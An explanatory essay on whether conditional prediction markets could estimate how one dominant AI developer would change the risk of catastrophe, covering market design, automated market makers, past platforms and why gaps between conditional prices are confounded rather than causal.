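# Conditional Prediction Markets on AI Concentration and Catastrophe

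## What conditional markets ask about AI concentration and catastrophe

A prediction market is an exchange where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event occurs. In a conditional prediction market, the bets count only if a further condition is met, and otherwise the exchange returns all stakes. Its price is an estimate of how likely one event is if another happens. The magazine Asterisk (2026) traces the idea of guiding policy with such estimates to the economist Robin Hanson, who in 2000 proposed "futarchy", a system that would use markets to evaluate whether policies work as promised.

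Conditional markets seem well suited to the question of whether the world is safer with a single AI developer in the lead. A government might want to know this when deciding whether to merge its country's AI companies into one project, or whether to let the largest of them pull further ahead. Traders could price the chance of an AI catastrophe with a dominant developer and without one, and officials could compare the two numbers.

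Arguments alone have not settled whether the West should have a single project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that can do almost any mental work a person can. The research organisation Forethought reviewed the arguments in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). A single project would have no domestic rival to race against, so it would have less reason to skimp on safety. But rivals also scrutinise each other's systems, and some publish safety research to look responsible. China might also respond to a merger by speeding up. Thieves would have fewer places to steal model weights (a model's trained parameters) from, but a better reason to try. Forethought said it was "very unclear" whether centralising would be good or bad overall, but guessed that it is probably bad because it would put so much power in few hands.

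Others who share this worry reach different conclusions. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* attributes most of the gains to an international project that has a monopoly on AGI development, provided something stops the leading country from becoming a dictatorship. The essay *AI centralization and the One Ring*, a deliberately one-sided case against centralisation, concedes that high safety standards may be harder to coordinate with many developers.

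These arguments don't estimate how large the effects would be. In Forethought's summary, centralising would raise the risks from concentrated power "by a little or a lot". A market would at least produce a figure, and people who bet on a mistaken view would lose money. But the figure would measure something slightly different from what the government wants to know.

### How a price becomes a probability

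The simplest contract pays $1 if the event occurs and nothing otherwise. A trader who thinks the event is 60% likely expects the contract to pay 60 cents on average, so at a price of 50 cents she buys it, expecting to gain 10 cents. Her buying pushes the price up. *Prediction Market FAQ*, from the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues from this that either the market is at least as good as the best expert over the long run, or anyone can get rich by betting on that expert's opinion.

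That explains why a badly wrong price should not last. It does not explain why the price should equal anyone's probability when traders disagree, and the economist Charles Manski pressed this point in 2004. Wolfers and Zitzewitz (2006), in *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities*, replied with a model. Their traders are cautious in a specific way (they have logarithmic utility, so each doubling of wealth is worth the same to them). At price π, a trader with wealth y and belief q wants to hold

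x = y(q − π) / (π(1 − π))

contracts, where a negative number means selling. The market clears when purchases equal sales. If wealth has nothing to do with belief, that happens exactly where π equals the average of all the q's. Take three equally rich traders who put the event at 20%, 30% and 70%. At 40 cents the first two want to sell in proportion to 20 and 10, the third wants to buy in proportion to 30, and the trades balance. If richer traders hold different views from poorer ones, the price becomes an average weighted by wealth.

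Manski assumed that traders care only about expected profit and therefore stake everything they have. At 33 cents, a buyer's dollar covers twice as many contracts as a seller's, so the market needs two sellers for every buyer, and the price means only that two thirds of traders put the probability below 33%. Wolfers and Zitzewitz regard this as the extreme case. When they spread beliefs over a range of ten percentage points and varied how cautious traders were, the price typically stayed within about a percentage point of the average belief. The match was worst for prices near $0 and $1, which is a problem for pricing catastrophes that traders consider very unlikely. Their model also assumes that the event affects traders' wealth only through the bet, but an AI catastrophe would almost certainly affect the rest of their wealth too.

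For ordinary events, then, it is reasonable to read a price as a rough average of beliefs. The US Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) now does so, crediting these prices with "informational value as to the probability of the event" in its proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026).

### Exchanges and scored platforms

Real-money exchanges have grown quickly, and the CFTC counts more than $25 billion of trading in 2025 on the prediction markets registered with it. Little of the money on the big exchanges is bet on questions related to AI policy. Asterisk reports that sport makes up roughly 90% of the volume on Kalshi, and that sport, cryptocurrency prices and elections make up over 80% on Polymarket, the other of the two largest exchanges. AI markets on the two had drawn about $25 million, on questions such as which company will have the top model on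 a given date, and the article judges them too poor in quality to help anyone make a decision. (Its author is a former chief technology officer of Metaculus, a rival platform, and now sells AI forecasts.) The article also found that among markets lasting 90 days or more, those with more trading were more accurate. A question about the 2030s would run far longer than that and would probably attract much less trading.

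Manifold runs the same kind of exchange with play money. New users receive 1,000 units of a currency called mana, which they cannot convert to cash, and each correct share pays one mana. The main reward for traders is their reputation among other traders. Anyone can write a question, so Manifold can host topics that no commercial exchange would list.

Unlike a prediction market, Metaculus has no shares or prices. Forecasters enter a probability, and the site publishes the median forecast, weighting recent ones more heavily. Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* stresses that nobody stakes money, although some tournaments carry cash prizes. The incentive to be accurate comes from scoring, so the scoring rule must reward honest forecasts. Metaculus' *Scores FAQ* illustrates this with the question of whether a fair die will land on six. If the score were simply the probability a forecaster gave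 to the actual outcome, an honest forecast of 17% would average 0.72 and a forecast of 5% would average 0.80, so the rule would reward exaggeration. Metaculus instead bases its scores on the logarithm of that probability, which gives the honest forecast an average of −0.45 and the exaggerated one −0.54. A rule under which honest forecasts get the best average score is called a proper scoring rule.

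The same beliefs can produce different headline numbers under the two designs. The three people above, at 20%, 30% and 70%, produce a market price of 40 cents and a median of 30%. The difference hardly matters on most questions, but on AI catastrophe a few people with very high estimates could pull a market price well above what the typical trader believes while barely moving a median. Metaculus also doesn't accept forecasts below 0.1% on yes-or-no questions, so anyone who thinks extinction in a given decade is less likely than that can't enter their actual estimate.

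### Joint and conditional probability

Suppose someone watches a bus stop for 100 mornings. On 30 of them, most people in the queue carry umbrellas, and the bus is late on 18 of those 30. It is late on 14 of the other 70.

A probability here is a share of mornings. The bus is late on 32 of 100, so the probability of a late bus is 32%. The joint probability of two events is the chance that both happen. Umbrellas and a late bus coincide on 18 of the 100 mornings, so their joint probability is 18%. A conditional probability is the chance of one event among only the cases where the other holds. The bus is late on 18 of the 30 mornings with umbrellas, or 60%, and on 14 of the 70 without them, or 20%. Multiplying the probability of umbrellas (30%) by the probability of a late bus given umbrellas (60%) gives the joint probability of 18%. The probability of umbrellas given a late bus is different,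 at 18 out of 32, or about 56%.

A person's joint belief about two events is a set of four probabilities. For umbrellas and a late bus, these could be 18% for both, 12% for umbrellas only, 14% for a late bus only, and 56% for neither. Someone who knows all four can calculate any other probability involving the two events.

A commuter who looks out of the window and sees umbrellas should raise her estimate of the chance that the bus will be late from 32% to 60%. But if she handed out umbrellas at the stop on a dry morning, this wouldn't change when the bus arrived. The 60% is the right estimate for someone who has seen umbrellas, but it can't be used to predict the effect of handing them out.

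The price in a conditional market on AI estimates the risk of catastrophe in worlds where one developer has come to dominate, for whatever reason. The government wants to know how the risk would change if it brought about that dominance. The two answers could agree, but they could also be far apart, because developers do not become dominant at random, and whatever makes one dominant may itself raise or lower the risk.

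### What "concentration" could mean

Before anyone can trade on AI concentration, someone has to choose a measure, and the obvious measures come apart.

One measure of concentration is a developer's share of the world's computing power for AI. This tracks the capacity to train large models and run many copies of them, which is close to what people fear or hope for in a dominant developer. It is unclear how to count chips that a company owns but rents to competitors, since the owner and the renter could each claim to control them. Because the measure is worldwide, even a merger of every Western project, the case Forethought examined, could fall short of half the total if China had built enough computing power.

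Share of revenue is easier to audit, but it can mislead when an accurate measure matters most. Forethought points out that a project without competitors has no commercial need to sell its most advanced systems. Such a project could keep its strongest models for its own use and report modest sales while its power grew. Forethought also describes the opposite case, in which a single project lets many companies adapt its models and compete to sell access to them. Revenue would then be spread across an industry even though computing power was about as concentrated as it could get.

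A third measure is one AI system's share of world output, regardless of ownership. If thousands of firms ran their business on copies of the same model, they would all share any hidden flaw in it, even if no company was dominant. Because this risk comes from uniformity, breaking up the largest developer would do little to reduce it if everyone kept using the same model.

Finally, concentration can mean control by one government, which might direct several mid-sized companies. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* argues that, if AGI could lead to a world government, it is better for the first AGI project to be led by governments than by a private company, and by several governments than by one. On that view, who controls AI matters a good deal, and a contract that mentions only a percentage omits this.

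### What "catastrophe" could mean

The outcome must be defined just as carefully. The most concrete version is mass death, in which a set fraction of humanity dies within a set time. Extinction is a small subset of that, with a lower probability and quite possibly a different relationship to concentration. One dominant developer could conceivably make war between rival AI powers less likely but a single unrecoverable error more likely, in which case concentration could lower the probability of mass death while raising that of extinction. Also, nobody would be alive to collect on a bet that extinction happens. Permanent loss of human control may involve no deaths at all, and a judge would struggle to certify on any particular date that the loss was permanent.

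The choice of definition determines which arguments the market can reflect. Forethought distinguishes three dangers: AI systems taking over, people using AI to stage a coup, and dangerous technology spreading widely. A pandemic that terrorists engineered with a stolen model could count as mass death if the contract treats misuse as "AI-caused". A takeover could count under all three definitions or only under loss of control, depending on what the systems did next. A bloodless coup that ended in permanent dictatorship would not strictly meet any of the definitions, because some humans would still be in control. Yet concentrated power, with dictatorship as its extreme, is Forethought's main reason for thinking that centralisation is bad. A government that consulted only a mass-death market could therefore conclude that concentration looks safe without considering the strongest objection to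 it.

### A running example

Pinning the question down means accepting some of these losses. One hypothetical case uses three events:

- C, the condition: one developer controls more than half of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2031.
- K, the outcome: an AI-caused catastrophe between 2032 and 2040 that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years.
- F, a third factor: fast growth in AI capabilities, measured over 2027 to 2029.

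F ends before C is checked, and K can only come after C, so a catastrophe cannot have caused a developer's share at the end of 2031, and that share cannot have caused capabilities to grow quickly in 2028. A tenth of humanity is more than 800 million people at today's population. K excludes a bloodless dictatorship, and C does not distinguish between a private company and a state project.

Every probability attached to C, K and F is an invention for the sake of the arithmetic. None of them is a forecast.

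## How a conditional market is built and settled

An exchange can price K given C in two ways. It can sell a contract on K and cancel every trade if C doesn't happen, or it can sell a separate contract on each combination of C and K and let traders divide one price by another. Traders who care only about expected profit would use the same probability in both designs. The designs differ in when traders can withdraw their winnings and in how badly they fail when C is unlikely. All probabilities for C and K are still invented.

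### The called-off bet

Suppose an exchange lists a contract for 11.8 cents that pays $1 if K happens, with everyone refunded if C does not happen. A trader who thinks K would be 20% likely given C buys 1,000 contracts for $118.

At the end of 2031, the exchange checks whether any one developer controls more than half of the world's AI computing power. If none does, it refunds the trader's $118, whether or not a catastrophe comes later. If one does, the bet stands. She then collects $1,000 if the catastrophe happens, a profit of $882, and loses her $118 if it doesn't.

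At a price of p, her expected profit per contract is

P(C and K) × (1 − p) − P(C and not-K) × p = P(C) × [P(K given C) − p].

The two outcomes without C add nothing to her expected profit because she breaks even in both. She gains by buying when the bracket is positive and by selling when it is negative, so she wants to do neither when the price equals P(K given C). Her estimate of P(C) affects how much she expects to make, but not whether she buys or sells. If she puts P(C) at 0.40, she expects to make $32.80. At 0.04, she would expect only $3.28, and the exchange would still hold her $118 until the end of 2031.

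### Splitting a dollar into joint contracts

Hanson's 2002 talk *Conditional Markets* illustrates the other design with a government that wants to know whether war is more likely if it moves its troops. For each dollar it takes in, an exchange issues four contracts, one for each combination of troops moving or staying and war or no war. Each contract pays $1 if its combination occurs. Exactly one of the four will pay, so a full set is always worth $1 and the exchange takes no risk.

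Together, the two contracts in which the troops move are equivalent to a single contract on the troops moving. If the pair costs 50 cents and the contract on the troops moving and war costs 15 cents, the implied probability of war given a troop movement is 15/50, or 30%. The other two contracts give the probability of war if the troops stay, and the government can compare the two probabilities.

Traders keep the ratio close to the conditional probability by swapping one contract for another, as Hanson explained in *Combinatorial Information Market Design* (2003). Someone who thinks war is more than 30% likely given a troop movement can trade 0.3 of a contract that pays if troops move for one contract that pays if troops move and there is war. If the troops stay, both contracts are worthless and she has lost nothing by swapping, just as if a bet had been called off. A trader who cares only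 about expected profit values the joint contract at P(move and war) and the contract on moving at P(move), so she stops swapping when the exchange rate equals P(war given move).

The same method reproduces the $118 bet on K exactly. At the invented probabilities, a contract on "C and K" costs 4.72 cents, and the two contracts without C cost 60 cents together. The trader spends $70.80 on 118 of each contract without C, so she gets $118 back if C fails. The remaining $47.20 buys 1,000 contracts on "C and K", which pay $1,000 if both hold. If C holds and K fails, she gets nothing.

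Bolton Bailey's *Futarchy would be better with combinatorial markets* (2025) gives this recipe and argues that joint contracts are better because called-off bets lock up profits. Suppose the price of K given C rises to 20 cents in 2028 and the trader sells her 1,000 contracts for $200. In a called-off market, she keeps her $82 profit only if C happens. The exchange has to hold that money until the end of 2031, because if she withdrew and spent it and C then didn't happen, the exchange would have to recover it from her. With joint contracts, the same purchase and sale leave her with $118 in cash and 82 contracts that pay $1 each if C happens. She can sell those contracts at 40 cents apiece and take $32.80 of profit immediately.

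Joint contracts also put a public price on the condition itself. Bailey worries that this could drive traders away from a branch once they see how unlikely it is. But he suggests that having no public price might be worse, since it would leave that branch to people who can't work out the odds.

The two designs can produce different estimates of the probability of K given C when traders disagree about C. Suppose two equally rich traders behave like the cautious ones in Wolfers and Zitzewitz's model, where the price is the average belief. One thinks C is 60% likely and K is 5% likely given C. The other thinks C is 20% likely and K is 45% likely given C. In a called-off market, their views on C don't affect the price, which is 25%. With joint contracts, "C and K" costs 6 cents (the average of 3 and 9) and C costs 40 cents, so the ratio is 15%. The joint design gives more weight to people who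 think the condition is likely. If the people who expect one developer to dominate also tend to be the least worried about it, joint contracts will make concentration look safer than called-off bets do.

### Three prices fix the whole belief

In the running example, P(C) is 0.40, P(K given C) is 0.118 and P(K given not-C) is 0.064. Multiplying gives all four joint probabilities:

| Invented probabilities | K | not-K | Total |
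|---|---|---|---|
| C | 0.0472 | 0.3528 | 0.40 |
| not-C | 0.0384 | 0.5616 | 0.60 |
| Total | 0.0856 | 0.9144 | 1 |

The four probabilities in the table must add up to 1, so three independent prices are enough to determine them. A different set of three could also work. For example, someone who knew P(C), P(K) and P(K given C) could subtract 0.0472 from 0.0856 and divide by 0.60 to get P(K given not C), which is 0.064.

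The price of a separate contract on K should therefore equal the combined price of "C and K" and "not-C and K". If it doesn't, a trader can profit without any opinion about AI. Suppose K trades at 12 cents and the other two contracts cost 8.56 cents together. She sells one contract on K and buys one of each of the others. If K happens, she collects $1 on one of her purchases and pays it out on her sale. If K doesn't happen, none of the contracts pays anything. She keeps 3.44 cents either way.

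She could do this with called-off bets too. P(K) is a weighted average of the two conditional probabilities, so it must lie between 6.4% and 11.8% whatever P(C) is, and 12% is too high. If she sells K at 12 cents and buys one called-off contract in each branch, she makes 0.2 cents if C happens and 5.6 cents if it doesn't.

The profit may be too small and too slow to attract anyone. To sell a contract on K, the trader has to deposit enough to cover the dollar she might owe. Counting that deposit, the version with joint contracts ties up 96.56 cents to earn 3.44 cents, a return of under 4%, and she may have to wait until the 2040s to get it.

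A trader may have an opinion about the branch gap, which is 5.4 percentage points at these prices, but no idea how dangerous AI is overall. If she thinks the true gap is 10 points, she can buy K given C and sell K given not-C. Only one of those bets will stand, and she can lose on it if she has the overall level wrong, even if she is right about the gap. Bailey told a commenter that no combination of trades guarantees her a profit. But if she trusts the market's P(C), she can size each bet in inverse proportion to the chance that it stands, buying 2.5 contracts in the branch with C for every 1.67 she sells in the branch without it. Her expected profit is then her gap minus the market's, or 4.6 cents.

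### A market maker for thinly traded questions

All of this assumes someone is willing to take the other side of each trade. With N events there are roughly N² ways to condition one on another, and most would attract no offers. Hanson's 2003 paper describes a worse case, in which one person knows something about an event and everyone else knows they lack that information. Nobody will bet against her, so the price in an ordinary market never reflects what she knows.

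Hanson's solution starts from a logarithmic scoring rule like the one Metaculus uses, with the scores paid out in money. He lets people take turns with it. The market always displays a full set of probabilities, and anyone can change them, provided she takes over the payment owed to the last person who did. If she changes the probability of outcome i from pᵢ to rᵢ, and i happens, her net payment is

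b × ln(rᵢ / pᵢ),

which is positive if she raised the probability of what happened and negative if she lowered it. The sponsor chooses b, and a larger b means that it takes more money to move the prices.

The rule works equally well as a shop that sells contracts. If qᵢ is the number of contracts sold so far on outcome i, define

Cost(q) = b × ln(Σ exp(qᵢ / b)).

A buyer pays the amount by which her purchase raises the cost function. The price of a contract on outcome i is exp(qᵢ / b) divided by the sum of the same term over all outcomes, so prices always add up to $1. The market maker can fill an order without finding another trader to take the other side.

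If b = $100, the trader who thinks K is 20% likely given C moves that probability from 11.8% to 20%. If C and K both happen, she gains 100 × ln(0.20/0.118), or $52.76. If C happens without K, she loses 100 × ln(0.882/0.80), or $9.76. If C fails, she neither gains nor loses. Her trade is equivalent to buying 62.52 called-off contracts for $9.76, at an average of 15.6 cents each, between the old price and the new one.

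After her trade, P(C) is still 40% and P(K given not-C) is still 6.4%, while P(K) has risen from 8.56% to 11.84%. P(C) did not change because the market uses a logarithmic scoring rule. *Logarithmic Market Scoring Rules for Modular Combinatorial Information Aggregation* (Hanson, 2007) proves that, with three or more outcomes, only this rule always leaves the probability of the condition unchanged when someone bets on one event given another. Under any other rule, a safety researcher who bet on how dangerous a dominant developer would be could accidentally shift the market's estimate of whether one will emerge, a question she may know nothing about.

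Each trader takes on the payment the market owed the previous trader, so the intermediate payments cancel and the sponsor pays only for the difference between the opening and final probabilities. The sponsor's maximum loss therefore doesn't depend on the number of traders. If the opening probabilities match the sponsor's own beliefs, its maximum expected loss is b times their entropy, −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, a measure of how uncertain they are. In the running example, that is about $96.10. In the worst case, where trading moves the probability of "not-C and K" to 1 and that outcome occurs, the sponsor would lose $326.

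Funding separate markets on C and on K with the same b would cost up to about $96.50 in expectation, slightly more than the single market that also prices every combination. Hanson shows that, in general, a sponsor who has paid for the basic questions can add all the conditional questions built from them at no extra cost. Adding F, the invented example's measure of fast capability growth, would raise the expected cost by at most $69, and traders could then bet on K given both C and F, or on F given C.

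Thirty yes-or-no questions have more than a billion combinations of answers, too many for a simple table. Markets usually handle this with a Bayesian network, a map of which questions depend directly on which others. The computation stays manageable if each question has only a few direct links. Laskey, Sun and colleagues used such methods to support live markets with 600 questions and simulated ones with more than 10,000 (*Graphical Model Market Maker for Combinatorial Prediction Markets*, 2018). However, traders can't freely bet on links the map leaves out. SciCast, one of the live markets, let users add a link but required a minimum investment to offset the extra computation.

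### Platforms that have tried it

The most notorious project of this kind, the Policy Analysis Market, never opened. The US Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency began work on it in 2001 as an exchange for political developments in the Middle East, where traders could combine events in a single contract. Hanson's work inspired the project, and he helped design it. In July 2003, Senators Ron Wyden and Byron Dorgan attacked it as a way of betting on assassinations and terrorism, because sample screens on its website had included a few such events. The Pentagon cancelled the market within a day. A contract that pays out if a tenth of humanity dies would be even easier to attack.

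Later projects drew less attention. IARPA, the US intelligence agencies' research arm, funded DAGGRE, a market on foreign affairs that ran from September 2011 to May 2013. It had about 100 questions open at a time and about 300 users a month, according to the slides *Bayes Net Based Combinatorial Prediction Markets* (Hanson, Twardy and colleagues, 2016). It paid people for taking part but not for accuracy. Its designers planned an interface in which users could "assume" an answer to one question and see every other estimate update. IARPA also funded SciCast, which covered science and technology and aimed for ten times as many questions and users.

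Manifold instead kept the called-off bet. If the condition fails, the creator of a conditional question can resolve it as "N/A", and Manifold then undoes the trades. Bailey's complaint about locked-up profits came out of discussions among Manifold users, and at least one of those users has since run a small decision market with joint contracts on the site.

Metaculus, where people forecast without trading, introduced its equivalent, the conditional pair, in 2023. A user picks one existing question as the "parent" and another as the "child", and forecasters estimate the child twice, once for each answer to the parent. In the example from Metaculus' *Introducing Conditional Pairs* (2023), the parent question is whether Microsoft's search engine Bing will reach 5% of the market by March 2024, and the child question is whether Google's owner, Alphabet, will fall below $1 trillion in value by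 2025. Forecasters put the chance of Alphabet's fall at 56% if Bing reached 5% and 44% if it didn't. Metaculus scores only the forecast whose condition comes true and drops the other, much as a conditional market cancels bets. Metaculus later allowed numerical child questions, but the parent must still be a yes-or-no question.

The parent and child also have their own forecasts, so Metaculus has four probabilities when three would determine the fourth, and no trader can profit by correcting inconsistencies between them. Taking medians can create inconsistencies even when each forecaster's own numbers are consistent. Suppose three forecasters all think the child event is impossible without the parent. They put the parent at 20%, 50% and 90%, and the child given the parent at 90%, 20% and 50%. Their overall probabilities for the child are therefore 18%, 10% and 45%. The median forecasts for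 the parent and for the child given the parent are both 50%, which together imply 25% for the child, but the median forecast for the child is 18%.

Metaculus also ran a tournament for this kind of question, the Conditional Cup, from October 2023 to the end of 2024. It planned to release one pair a week, about 60 in all, and the tournament's page lists 50. Only the branch whose condition occurs can be scored, so a person who forecasts both branches of all 50 pairs gets at most 50 scored forecasts out of 100.

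### When the condition is unlikely

Joint contracts give only a coarse estimate of a conditional probability when the condition is unlikely. The invented P(C) of 0.40 in the running example is too high to make this problem obvious. Suppose C were only 4% likely and the exchange quoted prices in whole cents. A contract on C would cost 4 cents, and a contract on "C and K" could cost 0, 1, 2, 3 or 4 cents, so the lowest price above zero would imply a conditional probability of 25%. Someone who believed the running example's 11.8% would value the joint contract at 0.47 cents. They wouldn't buy it at 1 cent, and nobody would sell it for nothing, so the market could show only that the probability of K given C is somewhere between 0% and 25%. If the exchange quoted tenths of a cent, the conditional probability would still move in steps of 2.5 percentage points.

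The problem remains at P(C) = 0.40. Rounded to whole cents, "C and K" costs 5 cents and "not-C and K" costs 4 cents. The conditional probabilities are then 12.5% and 6.7%, and the branch gap is 5.8 points, close to the original 5.4. But if the price of "C and K" fell by one cent, the gap would drop to 3.3 points, so officials who read the gap to a decimal place would mostly be seeing the effect of rounding.

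A called-off bet avoids this because the exchange quotes the conditional price directly, so 11.8 cents rounds to 12 however unlikely C is. But traders have little incentive to correct the price when C is unlikely. If C has a 4% chance, a trader who pays 12 cents for a contract worth 20 can expect to make about a third of a cent. Metaculus would score a forecaster's estimate for that branch about once in 25 questions. An automated market maker can store probabilities as precisely as its computer allows, but its traders also earn nothing when the condition fails. A sponsor could compensate by raising b, but it would then risk losing more money.

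### How consistent and accurate the prices have been

During the 2012 US presidential election, traders often failed to remove contradictions between prices, though in theory they should do so quickly. *The Extent of Price Misalignment in Prediction Markets*, a working draft by Rothschild and Pennock (2012), followed prices on two exchanges, Intrade and Betfair. On the afternoon of October 3, a trader could buy a contract on Mitt Romney winning for 19.6 cents on Betfair and sell the same contract for 29.8 cents on Intrade. Prices on the two exchanges differed at some point for all ten of the heavily traded contracts examined, often for months, and by enough to leave a profit of 1% to 5% after costs.

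To check that the profits were real, the researchers traded $3,686 on randomly chosen days and locked in an expected return of 6.38% over three months. Their purchases barely moved prices. The researchers suggest that the opportunity was too risky and expensive for small investors and too small to interest large ones. The exchanges also used different currencies and mostly served different countries.

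Prices on a single exchange could also contradict each other. In September 2011, a trader on Intrade could buy a contract on a Democratic victory for 49.1 cents and sell one on a victory by Barack Obama, the party's near-certain nominee, for 50.1 cents. Just before the New Hampshire primary, a set of contracts, one on each candidate to finish second, sold for up to $1.082 in total, although only one of them could pay $1. For a few minutes after the polls closed, the whole set cost 59.1 cents.

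The conditional prices are the most relevant to AI. Dividing a candidate's price for the presidency by his price for the nomination gives his chance of winning the election if nominated. Rothschild and Pennock expected this figure to be about as steady as the price of the party winning. For Romney it moved by several points from day to day. The swings were far wider for Newt Gingrich, who was much less likely to be nominated, as expected because dividing by a small number magnifies small errors. They also found that trading in a later event could stop while an earlier one was being decided. Shortly before the semi-finals of the 2012 college basketball tournament, buyers withdrew every offer for Kansas or Ohio State to win the final, and they returned only after the game. If traders in AI contracts behaved similarly, prices for K could become least reliable in the months when C was about to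 be settled.

Intrade and Betfair listed related contracts separately and relied on traders to keep their prices consistent. A linked market can do this automatically. *See Our Combo Markets*, a post on Hanson's blog, says that DAGGRE kept all its estimates consistent to the limit of the computer's precision. Consistent estimates can still all be wrong, however, and Laskey and colleagues tested computing time and memory, not forecasts.

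*A Combinatorial Prediction Market for the U.S. Elections* (Dudík, Lahaie, Rothschild and Pennock) describes WiseQ, a play-money market on the 2012 US elections in which 437 active users made 3,137 trades. Users could assemble millions of predictions, such as Romney winning Ohio but losing the election. They bought 514 different predictions, 261 of which had only one buyer each. Without an automated market maker, most of those buyers would have found nobody to trade with.

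The team scored WiseQ on all 1,275 pairs of states (counting the District of Columbia), with four possible results for each pair. For comparison, they took single-state forecasts from PredictWise, a site that combined polls and other markets, and used two rules of thumb to turn them into forecasts for pairs. One rule treated states as independent, and the other assumed that a candidate would win them in order, from his safest to his weakest. WiseQ beat both, and by more than it beat PredictWise on single states.

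This is encouraging but fairly weak evidence. Treating states as independent is a poor rule in a presidential election, since a national swing moves them together. WiseQ's designers had also built some correlation between states into the opening prices, so the result wasn't all due to the traders. And the 5,100 pairwise results all came from one election night, less than two months after the market opened, which is far sooner than traders could get feedback on a question about 2040.

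WiseQ could also produce conditional probabilities that other forecasters didn't publish. On the morning after the first presidential debate, it gave Romney a 17% chance of winning the election, and 41% if he won Ohio. Dudík and colleagues suggested that campaigns could use such figures to decide where to spend their money. But only part of the increase comes from Ohio's electoral votes, because in most scenarios where Romney won Ohio, he was also doing better everywhere else.

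## Why the gap between two conditional prices is not a causal effect

Even traders who knew exactly how much Ohio's electoral votes helped Romney would have had to price in the rest of the increase. A conditional contract pays out in the worlds where its condition comes about, and those worlds may differ from the others in ways the condition did not cause, so a trader who prices only the condition's effects will lose money.

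### How a trader can be right about causes and still lose

*Prediction Markets are Confounded* (Anders_H, 2015), a post on the forum LessWrong, gives an example with seven equally likely worlds. In the example, Hillary Clinton is running for president against Jeb Bush in 2016, and the North Korean leader Kim Jong Un is threatening to attack an American city with a nuclear weapon, though a rebel may overthrow him first. Everyone knows that the choice of president doesn't affect whether the attack happens.

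| Kim's fate | Election winner | Worlds | Worlds with an attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stays in power | Clinton | 2 | 1 |
| Stays in power | Bush | 2 | 1 |
| Overthrown | Clinton | 1 | 0 |
| Overthrown | Bush | 2 | 0 |

If someone made Clinton win in all seven worlds, there would still be two attacks. The same goes for Bush, so the risk under intervention is 2/7 either way. Researchers who study causation write the risk for Clinton as P(attack given do(Clinton)), where "do" means that someone brings the event about instead of just observing it. Without any intervention, Clinton wins in three worlds and Bush wins in four, and one world in each group has an attack. The conditional probability of an attack is therefore 1/3 given a Clinton win and 1/4 given a Bush win.

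A trader might reason that the winner makes no difference and therefore value both conditional contracts at 2/7 of a dollar, or 28.6 cents. Suppose other traders buy 1,000 Clinton contracts from her and sell her 1,000 Bush contracts, both at that price. Over the three worlds where Clinton wins, she takes in $857 and pays out $1,000. Over the four where Bush wins, she pays $1,143 and collects $1,000. She loses about $41 per world on average, even though she is right about the president's influence.

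Anders_H's market used joint contracts. A commenter asked whether called-off bets would solve the problem, and Anders_H replied that they are not enough by themselves. Both designs price the same conditional probability.

### Splitting the gap in two

The branch gap is the sum of a causal effect and a selection term, S:

P(K given C) − P(K given not-C) = [P(K given do(C)) − P(K given do(not-C))] + S.

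To see what S contains, we can divide the possible worlds into a first group where C will come about and a second group where it won't. We define a as the probability of K in the first group minus its probability in the second if C were forced to hold in every world. We define b as the same difference if C were prevented in every world.

P(K given do(C)) averages the risk over both groups, while P(K given C) covers only the first. The conditional probability is therefore higher by P(not-C) × a. By the same reasoning, P(K given not-C) is lower than P(K given do(not-C)) by P(C) × b. Subtracting one from the other gives

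S = P(not-C) × a + P(C) × b.

So S measures how much riskier the worlds that end up with C would have been anyway. In Anders_H's example, a and b are both 1/3 − 1/4, or 8.3 percentage points. This accounts for the whole gap because the causal effect is zero, as it was for the umbrellas at the bus stop.

The gap between two conditional prices is the sum of the condition's causal effect and a selection term, and the two prices are not enough to calculate either one. Even a gap of zero could come from a large benefit offset by an equally large selection term. The selection term is certain to be zero only if something unrelated to the risk, such as a lottery, determines whether the condition is met.

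### A safer arrangement with a higher price

In the running example, concentration reduces the risk of catastrophe and still has the higher price. Fast capability growth, F, has a 40% chance. One developer comes to dominate with probability 70% if growth is fast and 20% if it isn't. In 10,000 worlds, the invented numbers come out as follows:

| Invented worlds | Number | Catastrophes | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|
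| Fast growth, C | 2,800 | 448 | 16% |
| Fast growth, not-C | 1,200 | 240 | 20% |
| No fast growth, C | 1,200 | 24 | 2% |
| No fast growth, not-C | 4,800 | 144 | 3% |

Assume that F is the only thing that influences both C and K. A dominant developer then lowers the risk by four points if growth is fast and by one point if it isn't. An official who cared only about K would want a dominant developer in either case.

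The market prices point the other way. There are 472 catastrophes in the 4,000 worlds with C, so K given C costs 11.8 cents. There are 384 in the 6,000 worlds without C, so K given not-C costs 6.4 cents. Growth is fast in 70% of the worlds with C but in only 20% of those without it, and fast growth is far more dangerous whoever is in the lead:

- With C: 0.7 × 16% + 0.3 × 2% = 11.8%.
- Without C: 0.2 × 20% + 0.8 × 3% = 6.4%.

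Statisticians call this kind of reversal Simpson's paradox. An official who mistook the 5.4-point gap for a causal effect might break up the dominant developer, which would raise the risk at either speed of growth. The causal effect is negative, so the selection term must be larger than 5.4 points.

The gap would change sign once traders knew how fast capabilities had grown. By 2030, the two prices would be 16 and 20 cents after fast growth, or 2 and 3 cents otherwise. A trader still can't expect to profit today from knowing that this reversal is coming, because her gains and losses count only if C happens. Suppose she sells K given C at 11.8 cents and plans to buy it back in 2030. There is a 60% chance that growth is not fast, in which case C is 20% likely and she makes 9.8 cents if it happens. There is a 40% chance that growth is fast, in which case C is 70% likely and she loses 4.2 cents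 if it happens. Her expected gain (0.6 × 0.2 × 9.8) and expected loss (0.4 × 0.7 × 4.2) are both about 1.2 cents.

A commenter made a similar point about Anders_H's example, arguing that the Clinton and Bush contracts should have the same price once voters know whether Kim is still in power. Anders_H answered that the problem affects anyone who trades before then. Governments considering an AI merger may likewise have to act before they know about the likely common causes. They may never find out about some of them, such as how hard advanced AI is to control, because nobody has a settled way to measure them.

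### What happened in election markets

People have made the same mistake with real prices. Wolfers and Zitzewitz discuss two cases from 2004 in their chapter of Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets* (2006). In the first, the Iowa Electronic Markets, a small exchange run by academics, sold contracts on the Democrats' share of the vote under each possible nominee. On January 29, prices implied that the party would win 55% of the two-party vote with John Edwards, 50% with John Kerry and 46% with Howard Dean.

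Edwards had only a 15% chance of the nomination. To win it from there, he would probably have needed to campaign very well, or the public would have had to warm to his message, and either would also have helped him in November. If party officials had concluded from the 55% figure that they should simply hand him the nomination, he would have become the nominee without either of those things happening first.

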